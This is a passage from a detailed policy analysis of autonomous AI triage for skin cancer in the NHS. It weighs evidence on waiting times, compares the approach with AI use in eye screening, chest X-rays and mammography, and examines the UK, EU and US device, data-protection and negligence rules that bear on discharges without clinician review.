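The best evidence on waiting times is a short article in the British Journal of Dermatology by Carson, Fleming and colleagues (2026), *Real-world effectiveness of artificial-intelligence-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*. Its corresponding author is Rubeta Matin of the British Association of Dermatologists. The article uses public data from 24 NHS trusts that had introduced an AI triage system, very probably DERM, to measure the share of urgent patients who waited longer than the 28-day standard.

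The researchers used an interrupted time series. They estimated the trend in breaches at each trust before the AI arrived, extended it forward to predict what would have happened without the AI, and compared that prediction with what did happen. If breaches had been rising by one percentage point a year and then levelled off, this method would show an improvement that a simple comparison of averages could miss. The researchers then combined the results in a meta-analysis to estimate the average effect across the trusts and how much the effect varied between them.

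Carson and colleagues found no consistent improvement overall. Results varied widely, with fewer breaches than expected at some trusts and more at others. They concluded that the effect depends heavily on local circumstances and that hospitals should evaluate local effects, costs and benefits before the NHS adopts such tools widely.

The lack of overall improvement is surprising, because AI discharges should reduce breaches even if nobody else is seen any sooner. Nationally, about 18% of urgent patients waited more than 28 days in 2023/24. If AI promptly gave 30% of patients the all-clear, and those patients had previously been as likely as the others to wait that long, the breach rate would fall to about 13% with no change for the remaining patients.

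The patients AI discharges may rarely have been the ones who waited too long. A dermatologist can clear an obviously harmless mole at the first look, but a patient with a suspicious lesion may need a biopsy and then a pathologist's report. DERM does little to shorten the wait for biopsies and pathology reports if hospitals carry out as many biopsies as before. According to the company's figures for Chelsea and Westminster, 26% of patients have a biopsy under AI with review, compared with 27% under teledermatology alone.

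A randomised trial in another specialty had a similar result. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* describes how five NHS trusts used AI to move abnormal scans up the radiologists' queue. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, but patients with lung cancer were not diagnosed significantly sooner. Radiologists still read every scan, so the trial did not test autonomous discharge. It does show that time saved at the first step can be lost later in the pathway.

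Growing demand can also cancel out the gain. By the web page's figures, 51 of every 100 patients at Chelsea and Westminster stay on the pathway if there is a second read, and 46 if there isn't. An 11% rise in referrals would bring the number staying back to 51. Skin Analytics told NICE that urgent referrals were growing by 11% a year nationally, and Dovey reports a rise of 22% at this trust in 2023/24. One year's growth could therefore cancel out the whole gain from dropping the review. Waits would still be shorter than with the review, but patients would not notice an improvement.

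An interrupted time series can account for growth that was already under way, but not for other changes that coincide with the AI's arrival. If a trust lost two consultants or opened a new photography hub in the same month, the effect could be mistaken for the AI's. Trusts may also adopt AI after an unusually bad period, when waits would probably have improved anyway. That would bias the results in the AI's favour, so it can't explain the lack of improvement. Given these possible influences, the study is stronger evidence against a large, dependable benefit than against any benefit at all.

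The article also provides little evidence about the second read, because it tests the effect of introducing AI, not of removing the clinician's check. Most of the trusts were probably still using a second read for much of the period. If dropping it shortened waits at a few of them, the overall average could easily hide the change. Neither Skin Analytics nor NHS England appears to have published a reply to the article.

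Supporters could also answer that the 28-day standard covers only urgent referrals. If a trust used its freed hours for the routine list, routine waits could fall while its performance against the standard stayed the same.

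## Eye screening, chest X-rays and mammograms: where AI clears images alone

Software was clearing patients without a clinician in diabetic eye screening years before it did so in skin clinics. Since then, one company has won a European certificate for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own, and Spanish researchers have tested what would happen if no radiologist read the lowest-risk mammograms. The software makes much the same decision in each case, but what happens to the patient afterwards varies widely.

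| Image | Where | What the software decides | What happens to a cleared patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the retina | Scotland, United States | No diabetic eye disease, or no more than mild disease | Has new photographs a year or two later |
| Chest X-ray | Certified in Europe, barred in the UK | No abnormality | Stays with the doctor who ordered the X-ray |
| Mammogram | One Spanish trial, with radiologists reading in parallel | Low risk of cancer | Gets another invitation in two years |
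| Skin lesion | Some English hospitals | Benign | Gets a letter and no further appointment |

### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the leading cause of blindness and visual impairment among working-age people in rich countries, and it has no symptoms until it is advanced, according to *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme* (Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston, 2015). Health services therefore photograph the eyes of people with diabetes at regular intervals.

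Scotland started its national programme in 2003. Since the early 2010s it has used software to pick out the photographs with no sign of disease, and human graders look at the rest. *Grading diabetic retinopathy (DR) using the Scottish grading protocol* (2015) gives the grades as R0 (no disease) to R4, with patients graded R0 screened again after 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to grade, the patient must be examined with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye.

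The software only has to separate R0 from the higher grades, and the grades that threaten sight are at the top of the scale. Missing very mild damage probably does the patient no harm, because the disease normally passes through several grades before it endangers sight. DERM has a little of this safety margin, since it flags precancers and atypical moles as well as cancers. But a melanoma can arise on skin that looked normal, without passing through any stage that DERM would have flagged.

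In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first AI it allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff in a primary care clinic take the retinal photographs. Patients are referred to an eye specialist if the system detects more than mild retinopathy, and otherwise repeat the test in 12 months. In the trial that supported the authorisation, IDx-DR detected about 87% of the patients with more than mild retinopathy and cleared about 90% of the others.

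A sensitivity of 87% would look poor in a skin clinic, where DERM's default target for melanoma is 95%. It is easier to accept in eye screening because the patient will be tested again. Suppose 100 people have retinopathy that the system should detect. It misses 13 of them in the first year. How many are still undetected after the second year depends on whether they return and whether the software repeats its mistakes:

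| Second year | Still undetected |
|---|---|
| Everyone returns, and the new errors are unrelated to the old ones | About 2 |
| 80% return, and the new errors are unrelated to the old ones | About 4 |
| Everyone returns, but the software repeats every error | 13 |

On the most favourable assumptions, two rounds of a mediocre test miss about the same share of cases as one round of DERM, which misses two or three cancers in 100. The last row is too pessimistic for most patients, because their disease becomes easier to see as it progresses. The middle row shows how much the scheme depends on attendance. A patient who stops attending screening is in the same position as someone DERM has wrongly discharged, except that the screening patient has not been told they are fine for good.

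The benefit also shrinks as the gap between tests grows. Scotland and England have moved low-risk people to screening every two years, which reduces appointments but doubles the time a missed case can go unnoticed.

Eye screening also has the advantage that researchers can compare the software with people who have not seen its answer. *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* (2011) made this comparison on images graded under the English scheme. The local service had already graded every patient, independently of the study. Cases where the software disagreed with that grade went to internal arbitration, and those that the original graders had wanted to refer also went to outside arbitrators. DERM's second readers, by contrast, know that the software has called every lesion in their queue benign.

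That design still misses any case that the software and the graders both got wrong, because only disagreements go to arbitration. If the patient keeps attending, the software or the graders may catch the error in the next set of photographs, but skin services have no equivalent repeat check.

### Chest X-rays

According to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), chest X-rays make up around 40% of all diagnostic imaging, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. Software that reported normal X-rays would leave radiologists more time for the others.

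The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained the first European certificate for software that can report a chest X-ray as having no abnormality without a radiologist looking at it. The certificate allows Oxipit to sell the software, called ChestLink, for that purpose, but it doesn't show that hospitals use it that way. Nash and colleagues read the UK's radiation rules as requiring a person to sign off each report, which would rule out that use there.

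A normal report is also less final than a discharge letter. It goes back to the doctor who ordered the X-ray, who knows the patient's symptoms and can order another test. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. In the workflow they propose, the referring doctor could also ask a radiologist to read the X-ray. When DERM discharges a patient, the GP gets the result too, but the GP referred the patient for an expert opinion on the lesion and has no further test to order.

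Clearing a chest X-ray is a much harder task for software, because the image shows the lungs, heart, ribs and spine, and "normal" means that nothing is wrong with any of them. Researchers don't agree on what counts as normal. One Danish study separated normal films, which had no abnormal findings, from "unremarkable" ones, which had minor changes that the researchers had listed in advance. A looser definition lets the software clear more films, but some of them will show changes that matter for a particular patient. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to agree on a definition before any hospital lets software clear X-rays alone.

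Nash and colleagues report that, in studies that set the threshold for autonomous use, the software detected more than 99% of abnormal films but cleared only 28% to 67% of normal ones. The effect on patients depends on who is having the X-ray. The lower figure comes from a Danish study of hospital patients by Plesner and colleagues, in which only 28% of films were normal. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) used films from GP and outpatient referrals at an NHS trust, of which 88% were normal. The table applies a sensitivity of 99% to 1,000 films from each setting.

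| Setting | Specificity | Normal films cleared | Abnormal films cleared | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 28% normal | 28% | 78 | 7 | 92% |
| Hospital, 28% normal | 67% | 188 | 7 | 96% |
| GP and outpatient, 88% normal | 28% | 246 | 1 | 99.5% |
| GP and outpatient, 88% normal | 67% | 590 | 1 | 99.8% |

In the top row, about one cleared film in 12 is abnormal, even though the software catches 99% of abnormalities. The software also saves little work there, since radiologists would still read more than 900 of the 1,000 films. It would be far more useful for patients sent by GPs. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, a study at several hospitals where 29% of films were normal, found that AI could clear half of the normal films and cut reporting by 15%. Earlier studies estimated the saving at 8% to 17%. NHS England expects DERM to take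 about 30% of cases off the skin pathway, roughly twice the 15% found for chest films.

Many of the abnormal films that the software misses show something trivial, such as an old scar, so the number of misses is a poor measure of harm. In 2024, Plesner's group reported that the software's mistakes were, on average, more serious for the patient than the radiologists'. A likely reason is that radiologists know why the patient is having the X-ray. DERM has the same limitation as the software, because it does not use the patient's history.

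Kumar and colleagues' evaluation is closest to the setting where the software would be most useful, but it was small, and most of its authors work for Qure.ai, which makes the tool they tested. Its main measure was negative predictive value, which would be high for almost any tool when 88% of films are normal. Only 64 of the 522 films were abnormal, so even if the tool had flagged all of them, its true sensitivity could still have been as low as 94%.

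Nash and colleagues think that if hospitals stopped having radiologists read normal films, radiologists might read the others differently. Radiologists keep their sense of what normal looks like by seeing normal films every day, and trainees learn it that way. They suggest putting a random selection of the cleared films back on radiologists' lists, which would also show how often the software was wrong.

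Patients may be harder to persuade. In the Royal College of Radiologists poll in which 80% of people supported AI in radiology, only 5% endorsed autonomous AI, according to Nash and colleagues.

### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. AI can replace one of them, in which case a person still looks at every image, or it can replace both. Reports about AI in breast screening often don't distinguish between these changes, and almost all the strong evidence concerns replacing one reader.

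The main trial is MASAI, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 Swedish women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the final results. The software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. This cut the number of readings by 44%.

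The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. These are the breast screening equivalent of a wrong discharge, although some grow so fast that nobody could have seen them at the time.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
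| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The trial showed that reading with AI took 44% less work and was not meaningfully worse than reading without it, as measured by interval cancers. Headlines reported a 12% fall in these cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference of 11 cases could easily be chance.

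The other rows show that screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up later. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so the other 65 or so must be cancers that would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early will have spared some women worse treatment later, but others might never have known about their cancer if the software had not helped to find it. Later screening rounds should show how many cancers there are of each kind.

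MASAI therefore supports removing one of the two radiologists, but its researchers say it does not support removing both. Jessie Gommers, the first author, said the method "still requires at least one human radiologist". The trial's radiologists were also fairly experienced, and all used the same AI system and type of mammography machine.

### Where Britain's EDITH trial stands

The UK is now running a larger trial of the same idea, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), which is meant to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. It was originally due to begin in April 2025 with five AI products, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. Recruitment began in November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). There are no results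 yet.

ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, sets out three groups. Researchers assign whole clinic days, not individual women, to one of them:

| Group | Who reads the mammogram |
|---|---|
| Standard | Two people |
| AI as second reader | One person, then the AI, which looks for cancers that the person may have missed |
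| AI triage | One person if the AI's score is low, two if it is high |

If the readers disagree, one or more other people decide. A very high AI score always triggers this extra check. To count as an improvement, an AI group must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than the standard group, or about 220 extra cancers in a group of 220,000. It may recall no more than two extra women per 1,000 for further tests.

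EDITH will not test autonomous clearance directly, because every group has a human reader. In the triage group, though, a single reader will check each low-scoring mammogram, and researchers could count the cancers these readers find. That count would show roughly how many cancers the programme would miss if nobody read those images, just as the second read shows what DERM alone would miss. However, the readers will know the AI's score and may be less alert because of it.

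EDITH also avoids some of the weaknesses in the evidence on DERM. Each centre is randomly assigned one AI product, so a blind spot in one product would affect only some of the centres, whereas 18 trusts in the South East are getting the same skin algorithm. If the AI can't read a mammogram, for example because the woman has breast implants, two people read it, but she is still counted in the results of her assigned group. By contrast, the 2023 paper on DERM left out a quarter of the cases.

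Researchers plan to recruit for the trial until November 2028 and count interval cancers for three years, so the full results can't arrive before the end of 2031. The NHS will change how it reads mammograms only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as current practice, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

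The same health service is more cautious here than it is with skin. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that the AI has proved "as accurate at finding cancer in a mammogram as a human expert", but promises that a person will still look at every image. Supporters of DERM use the same claim of equal accuracy to argue that nobody needs to look. The difference is partly because breast screening starts with two readers, so AI can replace one and still leave a person involved, while a teledermatology service starts with only one.

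### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Researchers have considered removing both readers for several years. An early simulation by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, summarised in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, found that software could cut the workload by 17% by setting aside low-risk mammograms, which would include 1% of the examinations with cancer. In 2020, Dembrower and colleagues tried a "no radiologist" stream on past Swedish mammograms. The review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* reports that software alone could have handled many of these women without missing any cancer that radiologists had found, and estimates that this might halve the human workload.

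Based on the simulation, a radiologist would find about one cancer in every 2,700 of the lowest-risk mammograms. This assumes that screening finds 6.3 cancers per 1,000 women, as in the Spanish programme described below, and that 1% of those cancers are among the 170 mammograms cleared per 1,000. Second readers of DERM's discharges find one cancer in every 100 to 300 cases, which is nine to 27 times that rate, mainly because cancer is much rarer among women at routine screening than among people whose GP suspects it.

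AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, tested the idea on 31,301 women as they came for screening between March 2022 and January 2024. Software called Transpara classified each mammogram by risk. Under the AI strategy, low-risk mammograms counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the others with the software's help. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that every examination also went through standard double reading, so no woman in the trial depended on the software alone.

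| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Radiologists' workload | Baseline | 63.6% lower |

These figures come from AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Applied to the whole trial, they amount to about 30 more cancers found and 220 more recalls, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer.

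The strategy finds more cancers even though nobody reads most of the images. The extra cancers must come from the mammograms that radiologists did read, where the software pointed out things they would have overlooked. The higher total can hide cancers missed among the cleared mammograms. If the strategy found 40 extra cancers among the flagged mammograms and missed ten among the cleared ones, the total would still rise by 30. A programme could then find even more by keeping the software's help and having one person read the low-risk images.

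If radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% because they skipped that share of the mammograms, they skipped about 19,900. Having one person read each of those would halve the saving, to about 32%. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how many cancers that person would find, so the relevant figure in AITIC is the number of cancers among the low-risk mammograms, not the overall detection rate.

Other programmes may not get Córdoba's results. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* explains that Córdoba recalls a woman if either reader wants to, with no arbitration. This partly explains why standard reading there recalled 4.8% of women, compared with 2.0% in MASAI's interim results (summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*). A Swedish programme would start from a lower rate and might be less willing to accept a rise. Córdoba's radiologists had also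 been working with AI since March 2021, a year before the trial began.

Women are invited for breast screening every two years in Córdoba and every three in the UK. A cancer in a mammogram that no person has read could therefore go undetected for a year longer in the UK before the next screening, so a Spanish result is a weak basis for a British decision to drop both human readers.

### What makes an unreviewed clearance safer

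Four features separate the safer uses of AI from the riskier ones. They determine what happens when the software is wrong, so its accuracy is not one of them.

| | Eye screening | Chest X-ray | Mammogram | Skin lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine repeat test | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Narrow question | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Follow-up of cleared patients | Good if they attend | Poor | Good | Poor |
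| Slow-growing disease | Mostly | Varies | Varies | Varies |

Skin triage has the weakest arrangements for repeat testing, because a patient whose lesion is labelled benign is not photographed again unless they go back to their GP. The six-month text message that Julia Schofield proposed would help a little, but it relies on the patient to do the test.

Hospitals could photograph every discharged patient again. In the earlier example, a second DERM assessment of all 660 would cost £19,800 at £30 each, plus the cost of taking the photographs. Second reads would cost £11,220 and happen before the patients go home. New photographs would let DERM catch cancers that had changed enough for it to recognise, including some that a second reader would also have missed, but it might well miss unchanged cancers again.

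Skin triage falls between eye screening and chest X-rays in how narrow its question is. DERM checks one lesion for a short list of cancers and precancers, which is much easier to define than a normal chest. But the patient came with a wider question, and may have a skin condition that DERM does not name or a cancer on their back that nobody photographed. Eye screening software also looks for a limited set of problems, diabetic damage rather than every eye disease, but a person with diabetes comes for that one check and not because a doctor was worried about something.

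Follow-up of discharged skin patients is poor. For DERM, a discharged patient's recorded outcome is usually just the reader's opinion on the day. Breast programmes can count the women who develop cancer after a clear result, because these women come back for screening or appear in a cancer registry. MASAI could therefore report 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women. EDITH will follow women for four years in the same way, even though a human will have read all their mammograms. Skin follow-up is the easiest of the four scores to improve, since England already registers cancers and hospitals know whom they have discharged.

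How fast the disease grows is the hardest to score, because skin cancers vary so much. By the earlier estimate, about 70% of the known cancers that DERM would have discharged were basal cell carcinomas or very early melanomas, for which a delay of some months would usually do limited harm, but the rest were more dangerous. Breast cancers also vary, and interval cancers tend to be aggressive. A scheduled test two or three years away is little help to a woman with an interval cancer, so breast screening needs an accurate first reading as well as a repeat.

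So skin triage does badly on two of the features and only moderately on the other two, while mammography does well on three. Yet in Britain a person still looks at every mammogram. The comparison means that DERM's supporters can't take much reassurance from eye screening, where patients who get a wrong all-clear already have another appointment due. It doesn't prove that DERM's discharges are unsafe, since a very accurate test needs fewer safeguards than a mediocre one.

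## What the law requires and who answers for a missed cancer

No law in England requires a clinician to approve each discharge of a patient with a skin lesion. Only doctors may do certain tasks, such as certifying a cause of death, but ruling out skin cancer is not one of them. A hospital that lets DERM discharge patients without clinician review must still follow the rules on medical devices and automated decisions, and patients can sue the hospital if it runs the service carelessly.

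| Rules | Do they apply to DERM in England? | Must a clinician check every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device rules | Yes | No, if the certificate covers autonomous use |
| Data protection law | Yes | No, but a patient can ask for a person to step in |
| Radiation rules | No, only to X-rays and similar scans | Yes, according to official guidance |
| EU AI Act | No, only in the EU | No, but people must be able to oversee the software |

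NICE's requirement that a clinician review people with black or brown skin is guidance, not law, but a hospital that ignored it would be in a weak position if one of these patients sued.

### What a certificate for autonomous use covers

A medical device needs a British (UKCA) or European (CE) mark before a company can sell it in Britain. Devices are classed from I to III by the harm they could do. Manufacturers assess most Class I devices themselves, while an independent body must check devices in higher classes, most strictly in Class III.

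Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs a diagnosis in Class IIa by default. The software moves up to Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that sends home a patient with melanoma could cause a death, which puts it in Class III. Rule 11 does not mention autonomy, but a lower class is easier to justify for a tool that only advises, because the clinician who makes the final decision has a chance to catch the software's mistake.

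Britain's current rules come from an older European directive that has no equivalent of Rule 11. They usually put software that makes a direct diagnosis in Class IIa, so DERM holds a Class IIa mark in Britain but a Class III certificate in Europe for much the same task.

This difference explains why NHS England asked in February 2024 for either UKCA Class IIa or CE Class III certification. It also asked for an intended use that covers autonomous diagnosis. A CE Class IIa certificate, such as the one Moleanalyzer pro holds, is not enough. Edge Health's report for NHS England traces the requirement to a list of answers for trusts that wanted to acquire AI for the skin cancer pathway, so it is a condition of an NHS programme, not a statute.

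The East Anglian trust that reported stopping second reads in September 2024 must have relied on the British mark, because DERM did not get its European Class III certificate until February 2025. Skin Analytics' *Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust pioneers the use of DERM* (2024) also describes that trust as discharging patients without validation by its dermatology team, some months before the trust's own announcement.

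A certificate covers a device only for the purpose and conditions in the manufacturer's instructions. DERM's certificate does not cover ulcerated lesions, for example. The certificate allows a hospital to drop the second read but does not require it to, and it is not evidence that a particular hospital takes good photographs or follows up its mistakes.

### How Britain's device rules are changing

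Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published draft regulations on 8 May 2026. They would bring British rules close to the EU's, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *UK Medical Devices Reform*. Another law firm, Hill Dickinson, warns manufacturers in its *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026) that some devices may change class. If Britain adopts something like Rule 11, a new autonomous skin tool would probably be in Class III under both the British and EU marks.

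DERM would be little affected, because it already has the European certificate. Britain had planned to accept CE marks on some devices only until June 2030, but ministers have now decided to recognise them indefinitely, according to Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026). Ministers also tabled amendments to the Health Bill in September to prepare for a device licensing regime, according to Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026).

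A national commission on regulating AI in healthcare published its recommendations in the same month. Its chairs, a hospital doctor and a GP, write in the foreword to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that patients and the public consistently stressed human oversight and wanted accountability to remain clear. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Acceptance alone does not change what a hospital must do. Also on 6 October, the MHRA opened applications for a new phase of AI Airlock, its testing programme for AI devices. This phase will focus on monitoring devices once they are in use (post-market surveillance).

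### When a discharge is an automated decision

Data protection law comes closest to requiring a person to be involved in discharge decisions. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has set new rules for decisions made by software with "no meaningful human involvement" that have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on someone.

Autonomous discharge has no such involvement. The GP and the photographer are both part of the pathway, but neither decides whether the patient leaves it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, explains the test in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Someone who only entered the data or designed the system does not count. The reviewer must have suitable training and the authority to change the result, and must review the decision before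 it takes effect.

Spot checks are not enough either. If a hospital's clinicians review a random tenth of DERM's discharges, the other nine-tenths are still automated decisions. A second read of every case should pass the test, provided the readers actually examine each one. They overturn a quarter to a half of the proposed discharges, which is good evidence that they do.

A discharge is very probably a significant decision, although this is less obvious. Most discharged patients have harmless moles and lose nothing by leaving the pathway. But a patient with melanoma who gets a false all-clear loses access to treatment, and the ICO's guidance, which is still a draft, lists access to medical interventions among the possible significant effects. The ICO also advises organisations to protect everyone if they cannot tell whom a decision seriously affects, and a hospital cannot tell this without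 knowing which discharged patients have cancer. The government can settle the question by making regulations on which decisions are significant.

The rules are stricter for health data. A hospital may leave a significant decision to software only if it meets one of these conditions:

- the patient has given explicit consent
- the decision is necessary for a contract with the patient, and there is a substantial public interest
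- the law requires or authorises the decision, and there is a substantial public interest

NHS patients do not normally have a contract with the hospital, so the remaining grounds are consent and legal authority. In *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), the ICO interprets "authorised by law" broadly, allowing an organisation to rely on a general legal power if automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to achieve its purpose. A trust could cite its duty to provide care and its shortage of dermatologists. A challenger could reply that a second read by a person would achieve the same purpose, so explicit consent is the safer basis.

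A trust can easily overlook this when it drops the second read. For ordinary care, NHS organisations rely on the patient's implied consent and on a provision that lets professionals use health data to treat patients. Neither is enough for an automated decision, so removing the clinician changes the legal basis for the whole service, even though the photographs and software stay the same.

The hospital must also tell patients about the automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. In effect, patients can get a second read on request. If 5% of the 660 discharged patients in the earlier example asked for one, a dermatologist would need five and a half hours to read the 33 cases at ten minutes each.

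### Why X-rays need a person and photographs do not

The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require a hospital to ensure its records include a clinical evaluation of each medical exposure to radiation. Since 2024, the regulations have defined clinical evaluation as interpreting the information from the exposure, including its outcome and implications, but the definition does not mention a person doing the interpreting.

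The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* says software may support a clinical evaluation but "cannot be used autonomously". Advice for developers in the NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* likewise says that only trained human operators can be responsible for the evaluation. This supports Nash and colleagues' view that British hospitals cannot let software report chest X-rays alone. However, the government's guidance is not binding, and only a court could give a definitive ruling.

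The regulations cover mammograms and CT scans as well as ordinary X-rays. They do not cover photographs of skin or of the retina, because a camera uses no ionising radiation. They therefore require a trained person to evaluate an X-ray of a bruised finger but not a photograph of a possible melanoma. This difference exists because the rules are mainly meant to protect patients from radiation, not because Parliament compared the dangers of a missed diagnosis.

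### The European Union and the United States

Under the EU's AI Act, DERM would be a high-risk system because it is a medical device that needs outside certification. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design such systems so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each result, so a hospital might comply if a dermatologist monitored DERM's discharges and could reverse one or switch the software off.

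The duty does not yet bind makers of medical devices. It was originally due to start for them on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until 2 August 2028. EU data protection law already restricts decisions made by software alone. If those decisions use health data, it generally requires explicit consent or a specific law. Both sets of rules would matter to a pharmacy in the EU that used DERM Zero.

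In the United States, whether an AI tool may work without a doctor depends largely on the use the Food and Drug Administration has authorised, so IDx-DR may work alone but DermaSensor may only assist a doctor. Mammograms are an exception there too, because federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret them.

### One missed melanoma after an autonomous discharge

Suppose DERM labels an early melanoma benign and the hospital's system sends the all-clear automatically. When the patient returns 16 months later, the cancer has spread. To win a negligence claim in England, the patient must prove that someone who owed them a duty of care fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused the harm. It is not enough to prove that the software was wrong.

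The trust is the obvious defendant because it owes its patients a duty of care and, by Skin Analytics' own account, is the one that discharges them. Carelessness would be harder to prove. Under the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, professionals are not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what they did and that opinion stands up to logical analysis. The trust could point to NICE's guidance, DERM's certificate and studies in which DERM performed about as well as dermatologists. The British Association of Dermatologists' doubts would help the patient, but a practice can be reasonable even if other experts disagree with it.

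The patient would therefore have a stronger claim if they could point to a particular failing, such as a photographer letting through an ulcerated lesion, a discharge letter omitting the safety-netting advice, or a trust ignoring a run of missed cancers. If everyone did their job properly and the melanoma was one of the two or three in 100 that DERM misses, there may be no one to hold liable. A trust is liable for careless employees and sometimes for careless contractors, but software cannot be careless in the legal sense. No English court appears to have ruled on such a case, and a judge might decide that a patient whose GP asked for a specialist's opinion is entitled to a specialist's standard of care, whether a person or software provides it.

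The patient must also show that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the harm. For an early melanoma this should be possible, since almost everyone with stage 1 disease survives for at least five years. It is harder if the cancer was already advanced when staff photographed it. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor had mistaken a cancerous lump for harmless fatty tissue, and the delay cut the patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The patient lost because, even with a prompt diagnosis, his chance would still have been below 50%.

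If a patient claims that the lack of a second read was the failing, they must show that a reader would probably have spotted the melanoma. The earlier estimate that readers catch about 60% of DERM's misses would only just pass that test, and the less likely figure of 30% would fail it. But a court would probably rely less on averages than on the opinions of dermatologists who had examined the stored photograph.

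A claim against the supervising clinician would be weaker. A consultant who never saw the image cannot have misread it, so the patient would have to prove careless supervision, such as approving a lens the company had not tested. The NHS would normally pay any damages for a consultant it employed, though the consultant might also have to answer to the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors.

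Against Skin Analytics, the patient could allege careless design, testing or warnings. If the company had known that DERM often missed pink melanomas and had not told hospitals, that would be a strong claim. The patient could also use the Consumer Protection Act 1987, under which a producer is liable for a defective product even if it took every care. There are two obstacles:

- The Act covers "goods" and electricity, and it is unsettled whether software that a hospital uses online counts as goods.
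- A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Nobody can expect a test to find every cancer, so a single miss proves little.

The first obstacle is disappearing in the EU, where new product liability rules expressly cover software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. Britain has not adopted them.

People who gave evidence to the MHRA thought everyone in the system should share responsibility for AI, according to the Society of Radiographers' *10 key findings from report on regulation of AI in healthcare*. This principle is reasonable but does not help a patient who has to prove that at least one party was at fault. A trust that pays compensation can try to recover some of it from the company, and their contract may already set how they split it.

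### The same melanoma with a second reader

Now suppose a dermatologist looked at the photograph and agreed with DERM. The patient can ask whether a competent dermatologist would have passed that image, and expert witnesses can examine it and answer. Courts have handled such disputes before. In *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), a judge held that a pathologist had been negligent in missing a melanoma in a biopsy.

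| Defendant | What the patient could allege after autonomous discharge | What a second read adds |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An unsafe service or a misleading letter | A careless reading by one of its dermatologists |
| Clinician | Careless supervision | A careless reading |
| Manufacturer | Defective software, or careless design or warnings | A careless reading, if it employs the reader |

The patient could still lose a negligence claim, because the reader was not negligent if the melanoma looked so ordinary that many competent dermatologists would have judged it benign. If the reader works for Skin Analytics, the company and the trust may also dispute which of them should pay, although a hospital can't always avoid responsibility by handing part of a patient's care to a contractor.

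A second read therefore lowers the risk of a missed cancer and may also make it easier for patients to get compensation if one is missed. Without it, a wrongly discharged patient has to show fault in a system rather than in a person's judgement.

### What patients must know and agree to

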